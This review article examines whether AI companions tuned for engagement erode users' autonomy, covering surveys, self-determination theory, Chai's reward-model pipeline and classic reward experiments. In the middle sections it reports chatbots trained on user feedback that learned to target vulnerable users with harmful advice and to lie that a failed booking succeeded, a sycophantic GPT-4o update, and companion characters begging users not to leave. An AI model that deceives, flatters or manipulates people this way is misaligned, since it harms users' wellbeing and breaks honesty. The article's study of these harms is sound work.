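# Whether AI companions tuned for engagement erode users' autonomy and intrinsic motivation

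## Companion agents, autonomy and intrinsic motivation

A companion agent is a chatbot that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell products for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, where a user can keep up a relationship with a named character for months. Other people get much the same from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which most users open to look something up or get work done. Definitions differ on whether these assistants count as companions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of AI risks for governments, reserves the term for applications designed for emotional engagement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) counts any system that gives a person companionship, whatever its designer intended, and the care only has to seem real to the user. The wider definition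 is more useful here because people can grow attached to a product that wasn't designed for attachment.

Companies that run chatbots often track how long people talk and how many come back, and some train or design the chatbot to increase those numbers, which is called engagement optimisation. They usually measure how many come back by retention, the share of users who are still using a product a set number of days after their first visit. Critics fear that a companion tuned this way makes its users less self-directed, so that they chat compulsively, drift from friends and hand decisions over to it. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied a seemingly related question, how a person's own interest in an activity changes once somebody else starts rewarding it. Their findings may not carry over to chatbots.

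### How many people use them

The best British figures come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,028 adults, matched to the census, before enrolling them in a trial. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Younger people did so more, and heavy users of AI were eleven times more likely to have done so than others. Among people who reported some companionship use, 68% had used a general-purpose chatbot and 5% a dedicated companion product, and they could select more than one (UK AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends Report*). That amounts to about 22% of British adults for general-purpose chatbots and fewer than 2% for dedicated companions. If engagement tuning does harm, most of the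 people exposed to it are probably using general-purpose chatbots.

Two 2026 surveys of American adults probably found similar behaviour, but they defined AI companionship differently and so reported very different rates. In February 2026, according to the Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, put "AI companion users" at 27% of adults who use the internet. That figure includes anyone who had used a chatbot for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Within the 27%, about two thirds had used AI to entertain themselves, 38% for advice on personal matters, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Roughly 10% of online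 adults had therefore used it for personal advice and 5% when lonely, which is close to Pew's figures.

The same caution applies to the 31% figure in the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026). It is a share of regular language model users, not of all adults, and it includes people who asked for help with a decision. Perhaps 4% to 10% of adults seem to habitually use AI for companionship in the narrow sense. The rates for young people are much higher. The Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that one in five Americans under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, and Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that 52% of US teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

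### Motives and needs

Most of the vocabulary for the psychological question comes from self-determination theory, which Richard Ryan and Edward Deci began building in the 1970s. In *Self-Determination Theory*, Ryan and Deci (2022) call motivation intrinsic when people do something because they find it interesting or enjoyable and would do it with no other reward. Their standard example is a young child at play. Motivation is extrinsic when people do something for what it leads to, and it can be more or less controlled. A woman who runs only to get a discount from her insurer is at the most controlled end. If she runs because she would feel guilty staying at home, she is still under pressure, though it now comes from herself. If she runs because she thinks her health is important, her motivation is still extrinsic, but Ryan and Deci count it as largely autonomous because she endorses the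 reason. Most behaviour mixes several of these kinds of motivation.

The same grades of motivation apply to chatbot use, though a usage log would not show the difference. One person talks to a companion for fun. Another uses it to rehearse a hard conversation with her father, which she may not enjoy but thinks is worthwhile. A third logs in because he would feel bad leaving the character alone. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who describe guilt and shame at "abandoning" their companion.

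Ryan and Deci also hold that everyone has basic psychological needs for competence, relatedness and autonomy, and that thwarting any one of them does noticeable damage. A singer in an amateur choir meets her need for competence when she masters a difficult passage, her need for relatedness in the company of the other singers, and her need for autonomy if she is there because she wants to be, rather than because her mother runs the choir. In Ryan and Deci's account, autonomy is different from independence, so a person can lean heavily on a partner and still be autonomous if they do so willingly. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, a 2026 paper on socially assistive technology, argues that people forced to rely on themselves have independence without autonomy, and criticizes technology researchers for often confusing autonomy with control or choice. Leaning on a chatbot is therefore not, by itself,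 a loss of autonomy in the psychologists' sense.

The central finding about rewards is the undermining effect, a fall in people's intrinsic motivation for an activity after they receive a reward for it and then lose that reward. Suppose two sisters love drawing, and their grandfather pays the older one for each picture, then stops. If she now draws less than her sister, who was never paid, the payment has undermined her interest. Researchers test this with a free-choice measure, in which they remove the reward, leave people alone with the activity and other things to do, and time how long they continue the activity. Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation*, trace the method to experiments with puzzles and with nursery-school children's drawing, and stress that the effect applies to activities people already liked. Economists use a looser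 term, crowding-out, for any case where an incentive has the opposite of its intended effect, even while it is still in place. In their best-known example, parents collected their children late more often after a group of daycare centres began fining them for it.

Psychologists explain the undermining effect in more than one way. On the overjustification account, the older sister looks back at her month of paid drawing and concludes that she did it for the coins. According to cognitive evaluation theory, the part of self-determination theory that deals with rewards, a reward that feels controlling lowers intrinsic motivation, while one that feels like information about one's competence can raise it. *Brick by Brick* (Ryan and Deci, 2019) also lists controlling praise, surveillance, controlling language and tone of voice among the things that undermine interest. The theory may therefore be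 relevant to companions, which reward users with words.

The free-choice measure counts time, and people can spend time on things they no longer enjoy. This weakness matters a good deal for chatbots, and retention shares it. Kirk and colleagues separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker who has stopped enjoying cigarettes can still want them, and would score high on a free-choice measure if left alone with a packet.

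### Two meanings of autonomy

Ryan and Deci define acting autonomously as acting "with a full sense of volition, endorsement, and choice", and psychologists usually measure autonomy by asking people whether they feel that sense of volition.

Philosophers ask for more, though they disagree about how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes several families of theory. On what it calls the coherentist view, people govern themselves if their motives fit with their higher-order attitudes, wherever those attitudes came from, so an addict with no objection to her addiction is autonomous. Rival accounts require that people can respond to the reasons that actually apply to them, or can reason about their motives without anyone manipulating that reasoning. Bengio and colleagues favor a more demanding account. They divide autonomy into authenticity (having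 motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or deception) and agency (being free and able to act on those motives). They also note that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI. Below, autonomy in the philosophical sense means acting on reasons that a person would endorse and did not come to hold through manipulation.

A user can feel volition without this. Imagine a man who talks to a companion character every night and means to stop at eleven. The company has compared many possible replies to "goodnight" and kept the one that holds people longest, in which the character mentions that something has been on her mind all day. He is curious and fond of her, so he stays until midnight. Nobody has pressed him, and on a questionnaire he would truthfully report that he stayed because he wanted to. But he stayed because he thought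 she had something to tell him. She didn't, and he would have gone to bed if he had known that the company chose the line to lengthen conversations.

The argument depends on the last step. If the man learned how the company picked the line and didn't mind, because he enjoys the fiction and doesn't care who tuned it, the claim that he lost autonomy would be much weaker, and a coherentist would probably drop it. The philosophical question is therefore partly empirical, since researchers could tell users how a product works and see whether they still endorse what they did. People can also feel controlled while acting autonomously. A woman who sets her phone to lock the app at eleven may feel controlled when it does, even though she is following her own plan.

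Some recent work suggests that the gap exists in practice. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who used chatbots to think through moral and spiritual questions and felt that they were directing the exploration themselves, while the replies could subtly reinforce what they already believed. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) use the term "stealth influence" for cases where a system shapes a person's decisions without the person noticing, and they list heavy long-term users among those most often affected. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. But it makes clear that a study finding no drop in felt autonomy cannot settle the matter, because a questionnaire will mostly miss influence that respondents haven't noticed.

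### Three questions that people run together

"Does engagement tuning harm users' motivation?" hides at least three questions:

- Does tuning change why people chat with the companion?
- Does it change their motives for other activities, such as seeing friends, learning things or making their own decisions?
- Does it weaken their control over when to stop?

The answers can differ for the same person. Someone might enjoy a companion less every month and keep seeing friends as before, yet still be unable to stay off the app at night.

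Reward research applies most directly to users' motivation to chat, since the undermining effect is a loss of interest in the activity that earns the reward. If engagement tuning had this effect, users would lose interest in the chatbot, which would hurt the company but do little harm to many users. Critics usually fear effects on friendships, learning and decisions, and extending the classic experiments to those areas requires further steps in the argument.

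Displacement, in which a chatbot takes time or effort away from something else, should also be distinguished from a loss of motivation, since it can happen without one. A man may want to see his friends as much as ever but be too tired because he talked to the chatbot until one in the morning. Kirk and colleagues name sleep, exercise and socialising as activities that typically suffer when people overdo another. But an hour with a companion may equally replace an hour of television, so hours of use alone don't show a harm.

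People's control over stopping depends on how closely what they do matches what they intend, so a long conversation is not evidence of lost control if the person wanted one. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Giving them the cigarette satisfies the immediate desire but works against their wish to quit. A companion that always gives users another reply when they want one could do the same.

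In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users said their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, but only 6% said it at times discourages them from talking with other people. Asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family and 11% chose AI, with most of the rest valuing both about equally. These answers reflect only what users noticed, so the survey would miss influence that went unnoticed, as with the man who stayed until midnight.

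### Effect sizes and percentage points

Studies in this area express their results in two main ways. Effect size *d* is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose that, in a free-choice period, children who once got a reward spend an average of 8 minutes drawing, children who never got one spend 10, and the standard deviation is 5 minutes. Then *d*, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, is −0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, regardless of sign. Even at −0.4, the groups overlap heavily. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly picked child from the rewarded group would draw for longer than a randomly picked child from the other group about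 39 times in 100.

A percentage-point difference is one percentage subtracted from another. If the share of users who stay longer than they meant to rises from 10% to 12%, it has risen by 2 percentage points, which is also a 20% relative increase. Some researchers use the same unit for ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated chatbots that tried to form a social bond 7.4 points more engaging than chatbots that kept their distance, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 5.35 to 9.45. Converting such a difference to *d* requires the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread. A difference of 7.4 points would be a *d* of about 0.3 if the standard deviation were 25 points, or about 0.5 if it were 15.

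## How companions are built to keep users

The most detailed public account of engagement optimisation comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company got software to pick the replies most likely to keep people chatting. The paper's stated aim is to develop chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention", and the app had millions of daily users at the time. The software learned what makes a reply engaging from users' behaviour, so nobody at Chai had to work it out.

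### The Chai pipeline

Chai started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary chat transcripts had made the replies bland.

It then needed examples of good and bad replies. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of them is slow and expensive, so Chai took its labels from things users did anyway: whether they carried on talking, whether they pressed a button to get a different reply, and how many stars they gave when the app asked for a rating. Its main yardstick was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. For *m* sessions with *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₘ user messages:

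mean conversation length = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₘ) ÷ *m*

The continuation label applies the same idea to single replies. A reply counts as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it. For reply number *i* in a conversation with *n* replies:

label = 1 if *n* − *i* ≥ *K*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a woman gets six replies from a character and then puts her phone down, and *K* is 2. She sent two more messages after reply 4, so replies 1 to 4 count as engaging. She sent only one after reply 5 and none after reply 6, so those two count as failures. (The index ranges printed in the paper overlap by one reply, and the rule given here follows its definition in words.)

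The label doesn't record why she stopped. Perhaps the chatbot solved her problem in reply 5 and said goodnight in reply 6. Both replies still count against it, so a system trained on millions of such labels will tend to avoid replies that bring a conversation to a natural end.

Chai used these labels to train a reward model, a smaller language model that takes the recent conversation and a possible reply and estimates the probability that the reply would earn a 1. Here "reward" means a score for a reply, not something given to a person, such as the coins a grandfather pays for drawings.

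The last step is best-of-*N* selection. The chatbot drafts *N* replies to each message, the reward model scores them, and the app shows only the highest-scoring one, with no sign that there were others. This set-up doesn't change the chatbot itself. Chai settled on four drafts. Using sixteen lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but more drafts require more computing and can slow the app down, and each extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

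### What the tests found

Chai measured the effect with A/B tests, which randomly split users between two versions of a product. Irvine and colleagues report that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%, compared with the same chatbot without a reward model. Both figures are relative increases, and the paper gives no absolute retention rates.

The abstract presents the longer conversations as the cause of the higher retention, but the detailed results don't fit that very well. In a thirty-day test, Chai gave separate groups of new users three reward models, each trained to predict something different:

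| The reward model predicts that the user will | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The reward model trained only for longer conversations raised retention the least, and the one that barely lengthened them raised it twice as much. This second model was trained on users' requests for a different reply, which presumably mean they were unhappy with the one they got, so it mostly weeds out bad replies. Similarly, reward models trained to avoid replies with one or two stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, while one trained to seek out the top rating of four stars made no clear difference. A good part of Chai's gain therefore looks like ordinary improvement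 in quality, which few critics would object to. The tests can't show how much of the rest users would have endorsed, because Chai tracked only what they did and how they rated single replies.

Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the method's gain in conversation length, and the trend hadn't flattened at 24 million replies. A company with many users can therefore tune its app better than one with few.

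### Later practice

While Chai was still choosing replies with a reward model, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) described its next system. The paper names user engagement as the main objective and also uses retention, the industry's standard measure. In the new system, three fairly small models took turns at random within a conversation, each continuing from what the others had written. Over thirty days, with thousands of users in each group, the mixture beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both measures, although each of the three models alone had lower engagement than GPT-3.5. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the replies.

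Meta has done something similar at a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built from Llama 3.1 and trained partly on real users' conversations. Reward models estimate engagement, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot itself to favor high-scoring replies, a step Irvine and colleagues had left for future work. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight newly deployed models beat the baseline in week-long A/B tests, the best of them by 8.8% on "engagement breadth" and 19.4% on "engagement depth".

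These chatbots also got much better at following instructions, from 59.2% of the time to 84.8%. Engagement and quality rose together here too, so it is hard to separate the effects of the engagement training from those of better quality. A week is also a short time to learn whether people are glad of a new habit. Few companies publish this much about their training, so estimates of how many other companion products work this way are mostly guesswork.

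### Training on ratings

A company can end up in much the same place without trying to raise use at all. In ordinary preference training, people compare or rate replies, a reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and the company trains the chatbot to score well. Time spent doesn't come into it. But people give these ratings within single conversations. Someone who gives a thumbs-up on Tuesday night can judge whether a reply was pleasant to read, and has no way of judging what a month of such replies would do to her. If she slightly prefers being agreed with, the training will push the chatbot towards agreement, and a chatbot that always agrees may well be one that people return to. (Trials lasting several weeks, covered later, test how far short-term ratings mislead.)

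OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which reached all users on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

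A few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the updated model felt slightly off. But it did well on the company's standard evaluations, none of which tested specifically for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that people in the A/B test had been more likely to come back daily to the winning version than to its rivals. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. So OpenAI trained on ratings, then chose between finished versions partly by whether people came back. That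 second step is engagement optimisation even if no reward model ever predicted a return visit. It resembles Chai's choice between four draft replies, except that OpenAI was choosing between whole chatbots.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is often true, and it would be odd for a company to ignore whether people return, but a flattering chatbot can increase return visits as much as a useful one.

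The episode can't isolate the effect of any one change, because OpenAI made several at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. The flattery was also so blatant that users complained within days, so the episode is a poor guide to the effects of subtler changes. The version OpenAI went back to, from March, is a milder case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and those included the March one. That version remained the default for months, until OpenAI replaced it in August with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users complained that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

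### Learning whom to target

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how far training on user feedback could go if nobody intervened. To avoid putting real people at risk, they had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and give each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

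In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs again, and approved when it encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. In another setting, a chatbot was supposed to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

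In reality, not every user rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a population in which only 2% did. The chatbot learned to identify those users from clues in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the user descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

The result matters for how companies test their products, because averages hide harm that is concentrated in a few users. If such a chatbot lowers well-being by half a standard deviation among 2% of its users and does not affect the rest, the average effect across all users is a *d* of −0.01. A trial would need more than 150,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that effect, and most chatbot studies have far fewer.

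The obvious safeguards were only partly effective. In the therapy setting, the harmful behaviour largely persisted even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. Using another model to filter out bad conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the tickets and started talking users out of their trips. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

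These results depend on how the simulated users behave, and the researchers wrote them to reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows what training does when such users exist, but doesn't measure how many there are. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough. That seems right, but it leaves open whether even 1% or 2% of real users would approve of replies that harm them, and whether a model could identify those users from what they write. Identifying them looks easy, since companion users often talk to the same character for months. The experiment also doesn't settle whether training encourages slow dependence, because it used exchanges of only one or two turns. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, the training became too unstable to be informative.

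### When time rises and value falls

Flattery is one way that use and benefit can diverge, but a more general argument does not depend on deception or greed. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but the model fits a companion's replies about as well.

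Each user in the model has two parts. A thoughtful part weighs up whether the next item is worth the time, and an impulsive part simply reacts to the item in front of it. If an item appeals to the impulsive part, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the thoughtful part decides whether to leave. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the thoughtful part.
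- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the thoughtful part still has something to gain from another.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive part. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. The thoughtful part gets something out of 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and nets *v* − *W* from each. After that it would like to leave, but the impulsive part may carry on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which brings nothing and still costs *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

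expected time = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, the thoughtful part sees this coming and the person doesn't visit at all.

Take a companion with *q* = 0.9, *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, and let the company make its replies steadily more moreish without making them any better:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Replies per visit | Net value to the user |
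|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

In one example, visits get 50% longer while their value to the user falls to zero, and then one more small change makes the user leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises time spent leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. The company sees a run of successful A/B tests before the user suddenly leaves.

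The same increase in time can also benefit the user. If the company leaves *p* at zero and makes replies that interest the thoughtful part for longer, raising *q* from 0.9 to about 0.933, the average visit is again 15 replies long, but its net value is 7.5. The average session length is the same for this companion as for the one that is worth nothing.

Moreishness is not always bad, since the replies that people find hard to resist may also be the ones they enjoy most. Suppose that in the example *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. The user is then best off at *p* = 0.5, with visits of 11 replies and a net value of 6. A company that maximises time will raise *p* to about 0.9, where visits last nearly 19 replies and again have no net value. Tuning would therefore help users at first and later hurt them, while usage kept rising.

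The model assumes that people correctly foresee how a visit will turn out, so on average tuning can take away everything they gained from the companion but can't leave them worse off than if they had never opened it. Net harm is possible only if people misjudge their visits, or if the impulsive part of them can also open the app, perhaps because a notification arrived. Both seem fairly common in real life. The model also leaves out habit. Unlike economists' models of addiction, it assumes that past use doesn't change what people want later.

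A deeper objection is that the model treats the thoughtful part's preferences as the person's real ones, and the man who stayed up until midnight might disagree. The model also shows only that time and value can diverge; it doesn't estimate how often they do. But it may explain Chai's odd result. If some of the extra conversation was merely moreish, people would have talked for longer without becoming much keener to return, which is roughly what happened with the continuation label. Retention may be the safer of the two targets as long as people decide deliberately whether to open the app.

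### Levels, daily rewards and paid affection

Many companion apps have features that encourage people to open them for reasons that have little to do with the conversation. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined these features in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. From their list of more than 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that simulate relationships and let people customise the character.

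In November 2025, a researcher followed a script for each app: setting up an account and a character, trying the free features, buying in-app currency and a subscription, then cancelling the subscription. The script included breaks of 4 and 25 hours to see what notifications the app would send. Team members reviewed the recordings and noted each "dark pattern", a design feature that steers users' choices or information to benefit the company at users' expense, whether or not anyone intended it. They also noted human-like design, such as a character that claims to be hungry or suggests going out for coffee. Two people independently annotated everything after the initial set-up in each app.

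| App | Dark patterns | Instances of human-like design | Relationship levels | Daily reward for opening the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 63 | 51 | yes | yes |
| Linky | 59 | 18 | yes | yes |
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 | no | no |
| Paradot | 51 | 58 | yes | yes |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 | no | no |

The total is 276 dark patterns, and the annotators disagreed about only 23 of them. The apps' totals are close together, but they are a poor measure of how strongly each app is designed to keep users, because many of the patterns are about money. A typical one is a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross for declining. The totals also count a badly worded price the same as a slot machine.

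The features themselves differ far more. In Linky, Paradot and Replika, the user's relationship with a character has a level, certain actions raise it, and higher levels unlock things such as more "intimacy". The same three apps pay out in-app currency the first time someone opens them each day. Linky goes furthest. It sets new tasks every day, ranks users on leaderboards and has slot-machine games, along with "gacha" games in which people spend currency to draw random cards, some of them rare. It also puts the daily reward on the subscription page, so that collecting the one means looking at the other. Nomi has no games, levels or shop, and relies on the relationship. When the researcher announced plans to cancel and delete the app, Nomi's character begged the user to stay, and most of the others showed sadness or asked for reasons. (Experiments on such goodbye messages come later.)

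Some apps sell affection more or less directly. Replika shows the companion behind its subscription offers, and the companion acts pleased when the user buys it something. Paradot promises subscribers a "smarter, more emotionally aware" character. The app also notified a researcher that the character was forming memories of their conversation, then showed a sales pitch when the researcher clicked to see them.

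Rauh and colleagues describe what a new user encounters, but their short scripted visits can't show how people respond to it or what appears after months of use. They also checked a sample of app-store reviews by hand, and praise for human-like features slightly outnumbered complaints about them.

For *Gamifying intimacy*, Ge and Hu (2025) studied the Chinese companion platform XingYe by using it themselves for nine months. One of them talked to its characters for at least two hours a day and kept a journal and a log of the conversations. XingYe borrows heavily from role-playing games. Users collect affection points by talking to a character repeatedly, and the points unlock new storylines and cosmetic upgrades. Users can also draw cards for random rewards, and they can design characters and sell them to other users for virtual tokens.

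Progress on XingYe depends on regular use, not skill. Ge and Hu think that users may see a missed day as a personal failure, though they also think the game structure gives people a sense of control over the relationship. Two researchers' experience can't establish how common either reaction is. Unlike a well-chosen reply, affection points are a reward in the psychologists' sense, because the app promises them for an activity that many users already enjoyed. Since users earn the points just by coming back, they can't use them to judge how well they are doing.

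## Laboratory experiments on rewards and motivation

Rewards like XingYe's affection points have many precedents in psychology experiments. For more than fifty years, researchers have paid people, praised them or given them certificates for things they already liked doing, then observed what they did once the rewards stopped. The results are more consistent than the disputes over them suggest. Researchers are still uncertain how long the effect lasts and whether people who do less of an activity have also stopped enjoying it.

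### Puzzles, headlines and drawings

Around 1970, most psychologists who studied learning expected a behaviour to increase while it was rewarded and then gradually return to its earlier level once the reward stopped. Edward Deci, then a doctoral student, suspected that it could fall below that level. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the three experiments Deci published in 1971.

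In the first, 24 students came in on three separate days to work on Soma puzzles, which involve fitting blocks together to match a picture. Halfway through each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could carry on with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked, and Deci secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. In the second session he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third he told them that the budget wouldn't stretch to any more pay. To estimate the effect of the money, he compared how much each group had changed between the first and last sessions:

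effect = (paid group's time in session 3 − its time in session 1) − (unpaid group's time in session 3 − its time in session 1)

The result was −77.6 seconds, about a sixth of the break. With twelve people in each group, this was only marginally significant, as Ryan and colleagues acknowledge, although Lavorata (2013) presents it as a clear drop in *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*. In the abstract of the original paper, *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci wrote more cautiously that motivation "tended to decrease" when he used money.

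The second experiment followed two teams of four headline writers at a student newspaper. One team got 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the pay stopped, that team hardly got any faster, while the unpaid team kept improving. The third experiment repeated the first with praise in place of money. Deci told students who solved a puzzle that they had done very well, and told those who failed that it was very hard and they had been making good progress. Interest held steady among the praised students but declined among those who got no praise.

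Deci soon ran simpler versions, in which he assigned people to groups at random and measured their free choice once, straight after the session. Money again reduced the time they spent on the puzzles, though not when he paid them just for turning up. Praise increased that time for men but not for women, which he hadn't predicted.

A later direct replication of the 1971 puzzle experiment, again with 24 undergraduates, found no undermining effect. Time on the puzzles fell in both groups, and individuals varied greatly. Neither the original result nor the replication is strong evidence by itself. If the true effect is a *d* of −0.4, a simple comparison of two groups of 12 would detect it only about 15% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 100 people in each group. Ryan and colleagues, one of whom worked with Deci for decades, write that journals would very likely reject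 the 1971 paper today.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a better-designed experiment in 1973. They watched children at a nursery school and, according to Promberger and Marteau, picked roughly the half who took most readily to a new drawing activity. Some of these children agreed to draw in order to win a "good player" certificate. Others drew and then got the same certificate as a surprise, and a third group got nothing. Days later the teachers put the drawing materials out again without offering a certificate. Children who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.59% of their time drawing, compared with 16.73% for those who got nothing (figures from Lavorata's review). The surprise certificate did not reduce drawing time. Since those children had done the same activity and received the same object, the reduction seems to come from expecting a reward.

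Ryan and colleagues describe a similar effect in toddlers, from an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello (2008). The children were about 20 months old and almost always tried to help when an adult dropped something. Each time they helped, some got a cube that worked a jingling toy, some got thanks, and some got no response. On a later visit, the children who had earned cubes helped less often than either of the other groups.

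### How two reviews reached opposite conclusions

By the 1990s there were about a hundred such experiments, enough for a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce published one that found no overall harm from rewards and concluded that "teachers have no reason to resist" incentive schemes. Two years later, Cameron and Robert Eisenberger called the undermining effect largely a myth. When critics attacked the 1994 analysis, Cameron and Pierce replied that any meaningful criticism would have to include a reanalysis of the data.

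Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). They grouped tangible rewards by what a person had to do to get them. On the free-choice measure, a reward for simply doing an activity had an effect of *d* = −0.40, a reward for finishing it −0.36, and a reward for doing it well −0.28. Praise and other positive feedback had an effect of +0.33.

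An effect of −0.40 is the same size as in the earlier example of children drawing, where the rewarded child drew for longer in about 39 random pairs out of 100. The sum behind that figure divides the effect size by √2, because the difference between two people varies more than one person's score does, and looks up the result on a bell curve:

chance that the rewarded person does less = Φ(0.40 ÷ √2) = Φ(0.283) ≈ 0.61

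Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above the mean. If rewards had no effect, the split would be 50–50. A split of 61 to 39 is a real difference but a poor guide to what any one person will do. The split is also only approximate, because free-choice times can bunch up at zero or at the full length of the break instead of following a bell curve.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) went through the earlier analysis study by study in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* to explain why two groups of researchers got such different answers from largely the same experiments.

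The best-known disagreement is about dull tasks. Cameron and Pierce had combined interesting and dull activities, but rewards can't reduce people's interest in a task if they had none to begin with. In the eleven experiments that included both kinds of task and a free-choice measure, tangible rewards had an effect of −0.68 on the interesting tasks and +0.18 on the dull ones, though the second figure was not clearly different from zero. A simple average of the two is −0.25, which doesn't accurately describe the effect on either kind of task. Dull tasks can't explain the whole dispute, however, because every undermining effect on free choice remained when Deci and colleagues added the dull tasks back into their own analysis.

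The average effect also depends on how many experiments test each kind of reward. Equal numbers of experiments on praise and tangible rewards would average almost zero, because the effect of praise is +0.33 and that of tangible rewards is −0.34. Deci and colleagues had 21 studies of praise and 92 of tangible rewards, and their average for all rewards was −0.24. They consider that average nearly meaningless and calculated it only because Cameron and Pierce had done so.

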